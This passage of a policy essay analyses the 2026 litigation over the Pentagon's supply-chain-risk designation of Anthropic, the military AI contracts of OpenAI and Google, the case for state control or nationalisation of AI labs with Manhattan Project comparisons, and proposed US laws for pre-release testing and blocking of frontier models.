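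Her final ruling in August went further. She held that the designation exceeded the statute, lacked a reasoned basis and had not followed the required procedure. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing protected expression, and the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic too little notice and opportunity to respond (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). She found that officials acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (NPR, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

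Lin's reasoning depended heavily on how broad the measures were. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and her order expressly left the Pentagon free to do that. But Hegseth had also told military contractors to end dealings with Anthropic that were unrelated to the Pentagon, which Lin called a "secondary boycott". A disagreement over one contract does not explain why an aircraft parts maker should stop using Claude in its accounts department.

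The government's lawyers did not defend the ban as Hegseth had announced it. According to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told Lin before her March order that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and that the designation did not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system.

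### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit took a very different view of much the same events. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. They read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to grant it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing work that government users requested. In the majority's view, that was enough, even if the company's intentions were good.

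Anthropic answered that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". Lin had similarly found that the company could not use technology to enforce its two restrictions after deployment or directly see how the Pentagon was using Claude. The D.C. Circuit was more concerned about the next version, because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and Anthropic trains each new model before delivering it.

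Both courts could be right about the technology, because a supplier may be unable to switch off a model that the military has already installed but still be able to shape how its replacement behaves. The Pentagon could test each new version before installing it, though testers might miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

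The act also requires the secretary to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The majority accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic entirely instead of investigating every contractor's possible uses of Claude. It also held that any error in notifying Anthropic was harmless, because the company had received the supporting documents on 19 March and responded to them, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June.

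Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning on free speech. A company that alleges retaliation has to show that its speech caused the government's action. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a contract anyway. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long article in January calling for safeguards on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. Hegseth also denounced Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling" in a post, but the majority concluded that even this post was mainly about the refusal.

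The timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the designation, but weaker evidence that the refusal was the only motive, because Amodei had just made it public in a statement that also criticised the government's position. Lin had more reason than the D.C. Circuit to suspect punishment, since she was also reviewing the contractor ban and the order to civilian agencies. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain, and the failed negotiations are an obvious explanation for that.

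### The dissent

Judge Henderson had called the decision a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing. In her dissent she argued that the verbs around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", point to subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic, by contrast, had openly stated its restrictions in a contract. She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a ...". She did not decide the free speech claim because she thought the act did not authorise the exclusion.

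The text gives each side some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described a different kind of threat in its discussions of the act.

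The majority's reading covers a great many suppliers, because software companies routinely restrict how customers use their products and many can enforce those restrictions through updates. The secretary would still have to find that excluding a supplier was necessary for national security, but judges defer heavily to such findings. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

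### How both rulings stand, and the appeals

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. An American supplier that openly refuses a contract term can fall outside a law about adversaries but still be covered by one about "any person". The two courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile, but they concern different government actions. Neither court has to follow the other, and appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco.

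The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. It can't enforce Hegseth's wider boycott, and civilian agencies don't have to obey Trump's ban.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings for the executive. Three cases are weak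 evidence for a forecast, but they show that the full court sometimes overrules such panels.

The government, which lost in San Francisco, had also appealed Lin's March order. Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that the order was already before the Ninth Circuit, and NPR reported in August that the government was expected to fight her final ruling too.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

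OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems on 27 February, within hours of Hegseth's announcement, and then published parts of the contract. Under the published terms, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The original text on surveillance mostly referred to existing law, and critics quickly objected that it added little to that law.

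OpenAI renegotiated that part within days. The new text rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the models without a further agreement. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems, and involve staff with security clearances.

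Google signed a classified agreement in April. The contract is unpublished, but The Information reported that it permits use for "any lawful government purpose". It states that the models are not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Employees at both companies protested.

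In their written terms, all three companies single out the same two uses. Anthropic's terms prohibited them outright. OpenAI's weapons clause depends on what the law and the department's own policy require, so it would permit more if the department relaxed its policy. Google's clause is weaker still. "Should not be used" sounds like guidance, and the department will normally judge what oversight is "appropriate", since Google has no veto over lawful operations.

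Only the parties can enforce these contracts. OpenAI has said it could terminate its agreement if the government broke its terms, and its cloud systems and cleared staff give it some chance of noticing a breach. Google would find it harder to act on a breach, because the department could say the use was lawful. An American who suspected that an agency was using either company's models to watch them would have to rely on constitutional or surveillance law instead, and would first need evidence from a classified network.

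The president's memorandum NSPM-11, issued after both agreements, makes it even harder for suppliers to enforce contract limits. It bars suppliers from disabling mission systems, so a company could keep a prohibition in its contract but have no technical means to enforce it.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of claiming "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The president answers to voters, the secretary answers to the president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed, writing that the decision on "how best to balance the competing risks" belongs to the president and the secretary (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

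The Pentagon also made the practical argument that commanders need to know before an operation whether their equipment will work. If a supplier's restriction is vague, they may find out in the middle of a mission that the supplier reads it differently. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, so by that account it wanted the authority to decide on these uses, whatever it then decided.

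Anthropic's Amodei accepted that the Pentagon was entitled to choose its contractors and offered to help it move to another supplier. A restriction that a seller discloses before the sale is much less like a veto than an objection raised during an operation, because the buyer can refuse the deal. This is why the Palantir episode mattered so much. If the executive was only asking how a contractor had used the product, Anthropic was an ordinary supplier checking its terms. Hegseth's description was closer to the truth if the company was considering whether to obstruct a continuing operation.

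Amodei also argued that "lawful" is too weak a limit for these models. In his statement of 26 February, he pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. When people had to read such records, labour costs limited how many lives an agency could examine. A capable model can combine scattered records into a detailed profile of almost anyone, and do this for millions of people, so the same legal purchases would become far more intrusive.

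Similarly, no US statute bans autonomous weapons in general. The main rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" along with testing and senior review. The department wrote the directive and can change it. European law doesn't fill the gap for European buyers either, since the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

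The Pentagon's democratic argument is strongest where Congress has made a choice. If Congress had debated autonomous weapons and allowed them under stated conditions, a supplier that refused would be setting its judgement against the legislature's, though it could still decline to sell. Where Congress has said little, "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the secretary. Anthropic's terms would have left it to a company's managers, who are no more accountable to the public. Their advantage was knowing how the model fails, and reliability was one of their two reasons for refusing.

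The seller's argument also depends on competition, because a restriction is easy to defend when the buyer can go to another supplier. If one company had the only model capable of some essential military task, its terms would in effect be national policy. But the Pentagon had other suppliers ready in 2026.

### A refusal that competitors do not join

The eight agreements the Pentagon announced in May gave it other suppliers for its classified networks. On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief confirmed that 90% of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic, as Constantin reported. The next day Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would follow within weeks. Replacing Claude had taken about seven months from Hegseth's announcement.

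Anthropic's refusal denied the Pentagon contractual permission to use Claude in the two ways the company had ruled out, but did not stop it from obtaining similar models on looser terms. Anthropic, a party to the lawsuit, says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Any lab considering a refusal now has to expect both a designation and a competitor that will take the contract.

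The refusal did have some effect on those competitors. OpenAI rewrote its surveillance clause while the public was comparing its terms with Anthropic's, and it might have faced much less scrutiny if Anthropic had quietly signed. The litigation also produced Lin's ruling, which limits how far officials may go in punishing a supplier that refuses.

A joint refusal would have put the Pentagon in a harder position, since moving away from one supplier took months even with several others willing to help. It could have turned to open-weight models or built its own, probably with some loss of capability. It might also have tried to compel the companies to supply it. In February, officials had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to give priority to government orders. Competitors who agreed to refuse a customer could also face antitrust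 claims.

Congress could protect a company that refuses a military use when others agree to it. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill contained language barring the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. Such a rule would make refusal less risky, but the Pentagon could still buy what it wanted from a company that agreed to any lawful use.

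## The case for control by the security state

When Anthropic refused two military uses of Claude, the Pentagon moved its work to other suppliers, which it could do without owning an AI company. Some people think the US government will eventually need the control that ownership would give it, or should take that control before a crisis. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In one essay, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to follow soon after.

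Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive, meaning that the government would step in whether or not anyone liked it. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that such a forecast helps bring itself about, because it leads officials to see AI as a contest between nations. That effect is hard to test. But Aschenbrenner also argued that the government should step in, and his reasons for that can be judged separately from the forecast.

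### Why the state

Advocates of state control put frontier models in the same category as weapons. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thought a lead of a few months might decide a war. By 2026 the argument also drew on an existing model, Anthropic's Mythos. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Anthropic conceded the argument's central premise when it kept Mythos from general release, because it was admitting that some capabilities are too dangerous for an ordinary product launch. Reports in June suggested that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

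In *Locked Down*, Leicht points out that states have usually absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on violence. He says officials will ask a lab whether someone will find a jailbreak or steal the model from its data centre. A company can honestly answer only that an attack is unlikely or would take time, and an official who would take the blame for an attack may not accept that.

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns hacking, which is not enough to decide a war. Military importance alone has also not usually led to state ownership. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives the examples of electricity, steel, explosives and computing, which every modern army needs but governments mostly buy from private producers. Advocates of state control therefore have to show that private possession of a frontier model is itself dangerous, as private possession of a nuclear warhead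 would be.

Supporters of control by the security state argue partly from the risk of theft. A trained model is a set of files, so a spy who copies them gets the finished product without paying to train it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure a national project, says the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", or infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Aschenbrenner doubted that any private company could withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence. He wanted researchers to undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material, and have less freedom to leave. He also wanted physical protection for data centres.

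"Almost certainly" expresses a judgement based on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. The weaker claim, that a company alone can't hold off a determined foreign intelligence service, is easier to accept. But it supports government help with security more clearly than government ownership. American defence contractors have long kept military secrets under government security rules while remaining private companies.

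Advocates also say that no company has the standing to make these choices. Aschenbrenner asked readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. He argued that democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the military, so leaving military power with chief executives is the radical proposal. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute makes a similar point in Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, arguing that a company exists to sell products and earn returns, while a democratic state exists to serve all its people and answers to them. Wroe also quotes Sam Altman, who wrote after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic that it might be better if building AGI were a government project.

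This is a good argument against leaving everything to managers, but it isn't specific to the security agencies. A state's legitimacy comes from elections and public law, and voters can see less of the NSA than of almost any other part of government. Congress could claim the same authority by passing a statute.

The remaining premise is about time. If several labs are racing, each will hesitate to stop for safety work while the others continue. A government that had merged them could decide to delay a training run for three months. Aschenbrenner thought ordinary regulation would be too slow for a period in which the situation changed every week and officials had to act on ambiguous data. He also wanted a state powerful enough to stop other countries from building dangerous systems. (Whether rivalry with China really forces the choice is a separate dispute, taken up later.)

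He admitted that a government project might not be competent. His own history of the atomic bomb gives some reason for doubt. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full programme did not begin until December 1941. Centralising development doesn't make it safe either. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a scenario in which the US government runs AGI development directly, and identifies seven safety features to reduce the risks.

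### What each form would put in government hands

People who call for "nationalisation" can mean quite different things. Aschenbrenner thought AI researchers might become government employees but did not have to. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily and form a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would control the training of the most powerful models, access to them and their military use. Companies would return to civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed.

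The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, but the plan was smaller than that name suggests. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. All twelve members approved the proposal, which was the report's first recommendation. Congress would let the executive sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, which suppliers must fill ahead of others. Commissioner Michael Kuiken confirmed in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts. The government would have gained a large budget and priority access to scarce equipment, but the labs would have kept their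 models.

Neither project existed by late 2026. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump told TIME in September that he would not nationalise the labs. But Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. He also predicted that a frightening demonstration, such as autonomous hacking, would alarm Washington around 2026 or 2027, and something close to that happened with Mythos.

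The call for seizure has also come from the left. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for it in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), and a few days later he insisted in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he did not want to bail out the owners. He complains partly that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state, so handing their models to security agencies would hardly satisfy him.

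Under "soft nationalization" the companies stay private and officials acquire control one piece at a time. The Cairo Review sorts the partial levers into three stages that come before any seizure:

- Visibility: compulsory reports on large training runs and accidents, tests of models, disclosure of big computing clusters, and security requirements.
- Conditional permission: government access during training, approval of some releases, identity checks on users, and limits on publishing model weights.
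- Operational integration: classified development, secure facilities, government direction of some computing capacity, and priority access to chips and power.

Officials could also vet lab employees, classify research or impose a special tax on the labs' profits. The United States has some experience with the first stage, since President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to demand safety test results from developers. According to the Cairo Review, four events could push Washington to the third stage or beyond: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials discover too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

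It concludes that soft nationalisation is already underway. The approvals of GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 in 2026 look like the second stage. But the term becomes too broad if it includes every reporting duty, because banks and drug makers also report to regulators, and that does not make them nationalised. The term is most useful for powers that let an official decide what happens to a particular model.

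Equity stakes would give the government money and perhaps votes. OpenAI's Altman suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times story that Moon summarised in July (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). When TIME asked Trump about taking shares, he said "I might" and pointed to the profit on the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company, and R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* describes Trump as an ally of that idea.

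A government's control over a lab it partly owns depends heavily on the size of its stake and the rights attached to it. An owner of half the shares can usually block or force most decisions, but an owner of 5% can't outvote the rest. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the labs see government shareholders as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. If he is right, a small stake could leave the state with less control, because it would lose money whenever it restricted a company it partly owned.

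In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue that the government should build its own AI. They use "public AI" to mean that the government would own and run data centres, cloud services, datasets and models alongside the private ones, and would also regulate private AI companies somewhat as it regulates utilities. They say relying on a few unregulated "national champions" is itself a security risk. They particularly stress hiring technical staff, because a government that contracts out all its expertise can't judge what it is buying. The National AI Research Resource, an existing federal pilot, gives researchers access to computing and data, but they consider it too small and not truly public.

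Under this plan, the government would have its own models but no power to seize anyone else's. An agency with a capable model of its own would have less reason to punish a supplier for refusing a military use. The proposal also includes regulation because the government would still need a way to stop a dangerous private release.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945, is the usual model for a government takeover. The table compares the project with frontier AI in 2026.

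| | The bomb programme | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The government paid almost everything, about $2 billion | Private investors pay for most of the models and data centres |
| Firms | Many contractors, such as DuPont and Union Carbide, worked for one army command | Rival labs in several countries compete for customers |
| Civilian use | None during the war | Businesses and individuals already depend on the models |
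| Secrecy | Most workers did not know what they were making | Companies sell access to the public but guard the weights |
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips |

The government could start the Manhattan Project from almost nothing because no company had a nuclear business to take over. The project cost more than $30 billion in today's money, while Microsoft and the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta AI are each worth over $1 trillion. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, which rules out the kind of confiscation Ackerman wants unless the courts change their interpretation. The Cairo Review expects Washington to avoid direct control for as long as possible because of disputes over compensation, intellectual property, liability and antitrust.

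Private firms were essential to the atomic bomb too. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plants at Hanford, in Washington state. But the government owned the plants and the product, and companies that make parts for nuclear weapons today never possess a finished one. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in a footnote that his AI project would be far more private than any earlier programme for a weapon of mass destruction.

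The comparison is weakest on civilian use. Aschenbrenner replied that military technology often reaches the market later, citing Boeing, which built bombers before it used the same technology in the 707 airliner. But AI reached customers first, and the eighteen-day restriction on Fable 5 showed what happens to them when the government suddenly treats a product as a weapon. A government that took over a lab would have to run a commercial service for all its users or switch it off.

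A better reason to take the nuclear analogy seriously is that both technologies depend on a scarce ingredient. A country can't make a bomb without uranium or plutonium, and it can't currently train a frontier model without many advanced chips. Leicht thinks this makes lasting state control feasible, since AI depends on large, visible data centres and governments could use AI to watch for unauthorised development. But chips differ from bombs in having many ordinary uses. Jensen Huang, who has an obvious commercial interest because his company Nvidia sells the chips, told an audience that he recommends them to his family and "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody".

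Officials hid the Manhattan Project from most of the US government but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. As a senator he had asked about the spending at Hanford, but stopped when the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, asked him to. Aschenbrenner says that Congress did not know about the project, which is nearly right. In 1944 officials briefed seven congressional leaders, whose help they needed to get the money approved. Meanwhile Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing the design to the Soviet Union despite Army guards, censorship and background checks. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. A government AI project might be harder to penetrate than a company, but the Manhattan Project is poor evidence that it would be secure.

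Some of the scientists tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent Stimson the Franck Report. They argued that the American monopoly would not last, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control harder to negotiate. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

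Days later, four senior scientists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials therefore had expert advice on both sides when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and reasonable people still disagree about whether a demonstration would have worked. But the Chicago group could not legally take its argument to Congress or the newspapers, and the public did not see its report, which correctly predicted the arms race, until the following year.

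Military control of the project ended soon after the war. A bill in 1945 would have let serving officers run the new atomic agency, and many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The commission took over from the army at the start of 1947.

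Supporters of an AI project can cite the handover to the Atomic Energy Commission as proof that emergency powers need not be permanent. But the commission was still very secretive. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on the material for bombs and treated most information about making them as secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. Japan's surrender also gave the government an obvious occasion for the handover. If officials justify an AI project by a long rivalry, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees the emergency is over.

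### Checks on the president

A president with exclusive control of the strongest models could use them to watch opponents, influence an election or stay in power. Aschenbrenner replies that the army could already seize power, but that constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long prevented this. He trusts those institutions more than the AI labs' special governance structures, which he says collapsed at their first test.

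His own reasoning weakens the reply. He warned that a chief executive could stage a coup without employees' help, because AI would be doing most of their work. A president could do the same if AI replaced the officers, analysts and police who might otherwise refuse. The old checks depend on a ruler needing many people's cooperation, so they would protect much less in a government that had automated those jobs, unless someone outside the executive could inspect what the models were doing and stop it.

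Congress is the usual candidate for overseeing secret programmes, and its record is mixed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee had its own staff and could write legislation, so officials had to take it seriously. But it also became one of the nuclear industry's strongest supporters, and was often more interested in expanding the nuclear programme than in questioning it.

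Briefings for a few leaders are a much weaker check. After 2001 the Bush administration told only a few members of Congress about the NSA's warrantless surveillance of Americans' communications. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney in 2003 that he could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers. He could not tell the public, who learned of the surveillance from a newspaper more than two years later.

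Congress can therefore answer part of the objection, if the law gives a committee full information, technical staff and control of the project's funding. Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate should also confirm the project's leaders. These measures wouldn't help much if the president's party controlled Congress and preferred not to investigate, and voters couldn't easily punish that failure if they never heard about it.

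Leicht expects security agencies to gain control whatever their critics say, so he concentrates on dividing it. He argues that once officials classify the important facts, the intelligence agencies can claim that only they understand the problem, and their role keeps growing. He would keep civilian testers such as CAISI involved, build up independent evaluators and protect whistleblowers. He also wants Congress to pass even an imperfect AI law soon, because he thinks laws written in a panic tend to give the executive more power. He cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001.

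### Favouritism, lost talent and excluded allies

Officials who control access to chips, contracts and releases can reward the companies they like. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects that a government with shares in AI companies would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. A full merger of the labs would avoid favouring one over another, but any company outside the merger would have to compete with a state-backed rival.

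Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* proposes that a separate public fund hold the government's equity stakes, with limited or no voting rights, and that the ministries that regulate or buy AI have no part in managing them. This would reduce the temptation to favour a company, but it would also give the government no say over what the company builds or releases. The stake could therefore share the profits of AI with the public but would do nothing about spies or dangerous models.

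Government control could also drive researchers away, and a lab that lost its best people could fall behind even with all the computing power the state could provide. Aschenbrenner's security measures would ask highly sought-after engineers to accept surveillance at work and restrictions on leaving. Foreign staff might not qualify to work there. His supporters can answer that Los Alamos recruited brilliant people under harsh conditions, many of them refugees from Europe, but those scientists were helping to fight a world war and had few comparable places to work. The Cairo Review notes that even Beijing, which could take over a lab far more easily than Washington could, mostly prefers to steer private companies through procurement, standards and access to computing.

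Closed projects also lose outside criticism. METR and Redwood Research could analyse OpenAI's accident in July because the company gave them access and they were free to publish. Leicht fears that if intelligence agencies handle such failures, independent researchers will have nobody to talk to. The Cairo Review adds that secretive American controls make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, because a customer who has downloaded a model need not worry that Washington will withdraw it.

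Aschenbrenner proposed a coalition with Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members, and cited the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to pool their work on the bomb. But most members of Congress had never heard of the agreement when they passed the 1946 act, which barred the sharing of atomic secrets with any other country, Britain included. Within months, the British government decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, and it did not regain full cooperation with the United States until 1958.

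## The case for company decisions under published law

A government can restrain AI companies without owning them or directing them in secret. Congress could pass a law stating what a developer must do before releasing a model, when an official may stop the release, and how a court can review the official's reasons. Within those limits, the company would still choose what to build and when to sell it.

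Groups that agree on little else support some version of letting companies decide under published law. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for binding federal rules. The Center for American Progress wants them because it doesn't trust any president with sole control, and many AI safety advocates do because they don't trust the labs. These groups disagree about what should happen when the government objects to a model that a company wants to release.

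### Why leave the decision with companies

Developers can't comply with an unwritten standard. On 26 June, the day OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting a model approved. Under a published law, a developer could read the requirements before paying for training, and could go to court if an official added new ones.

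Delay also costs companies money. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted by Willison (2026), argues that a lab has only a few months after a release before competitors catch up and its profit margins shrink. He also doubts that anyone would build $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government. These are good reasons for a quick and predictable review, but a regulator with a firm deadline would meet both concerns, so they don't show that the company should make the final decision.

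One argument for company control is that a lab knows more about its model than the government does. The lab has the model, the test results and the people who built it, and the government has to go through the lab for access to all three. An official who approves each release will often depend on what the lab reports, but will take the blame if something goes wrong, and so has a reason to delay approval. However, the people who know most about a model also gain most from selling it, which weakens the argument.

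A published rule would also make favouritism harder, because a company whose model was held back could challenge the decision in court if a competitor's model had passed with the same test results.

### What the proposals would let the government do

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on 2 June, the day President Trump signed his executive order. The blueprint says democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules. It would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. But CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

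Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a much stricter framework, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. It published the framework alongside *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The government would test models and could block or reverse the deployment of any that failed, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology review of OpenAI's blueprint.

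In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would make a model much harder to block. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

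Amodei's position had changed again by the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

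The most detailed bill in Congress is the Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) describes it as part of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act, which the two released as a discussion draft in June. The Commerce secretary could suspend a model's release, its development or its use inside the company, according to the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

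Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. The bill would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would also impose fines, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (Tom's Hardware).

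| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what showing | Limits, review and penalties | Disclosure and other duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Nobody; CAISI recommends changes | None | The developer may release if CAISI misses its deadline | The developer publishes CAISI's findings and its own response, and hires a yearly auditor |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The court owes the department no deference | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
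| Amodei's plan, November | The government | Risky training | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside labs |
| Center for American Progress | The executive, under a temporary power | Standards that Congress would set | Court review, and perhaps a congressional override | The government discloses any restriction |
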